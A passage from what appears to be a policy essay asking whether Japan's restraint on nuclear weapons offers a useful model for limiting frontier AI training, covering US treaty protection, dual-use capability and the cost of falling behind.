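The United States can still offer Japan some credible protection against the worst uses of AI. In 2019, the two governments agreed that a cyberattack could, in certain circumstances, count as an armed attack under their security treaty. But the treaty would not compensate Japanese companies that lost customers to foreign competitors with better models, and it does not oblige the United States to share its own models.

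Finally, civilian nuclear power is useful without a weapon, and a power station doesn't need weapons-grade uranium. General-purpose AI has no comparable level of capability that is enough for civilian use but too low for an attacker, because almost every customer would prefer a more capable model, and one that finds security flaws for a bank can also find them for an attacker. The robots and specialised industrial systems that Japan emphasises come closest to a civilian use of AI that doesn't need a frontier model. They may need far less computation, but many companies will still want to connect them to one.

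### Does the comparison survive?

The best argument against the comparison is that Japan would lose a growing amount of potential income each year without frontier AI, whereas it can go without a bomb for decades and lose nothing in its factories, hospitals or schools. It would also find it harder to reverse its decision on AI over time, because its chips would age and its engineers would fall behind the best methods. Its plutonium and nuclear plants would still be there if it decided to build a bomb.

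This argument is convincing against a pledge to give up using frontier AI, but less so against a limit on training alone. Japan has no frontier model of its own, so a high limit would change little at first, and its companies could keep using foreign models while they developed robots and industrial software. If the limit applied to every country and stopped progress at the frontier, Japan's latent capacity would also keep much more of its value.

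That reply assumes that foreign suppliers keep serving Japan and that other countries observe the limit too. If Japan stopped alone and then lost access to American models, it would have neither a frontier model to use nor a team with recent experience of training one. It could start building its own again, but catching up might take years.
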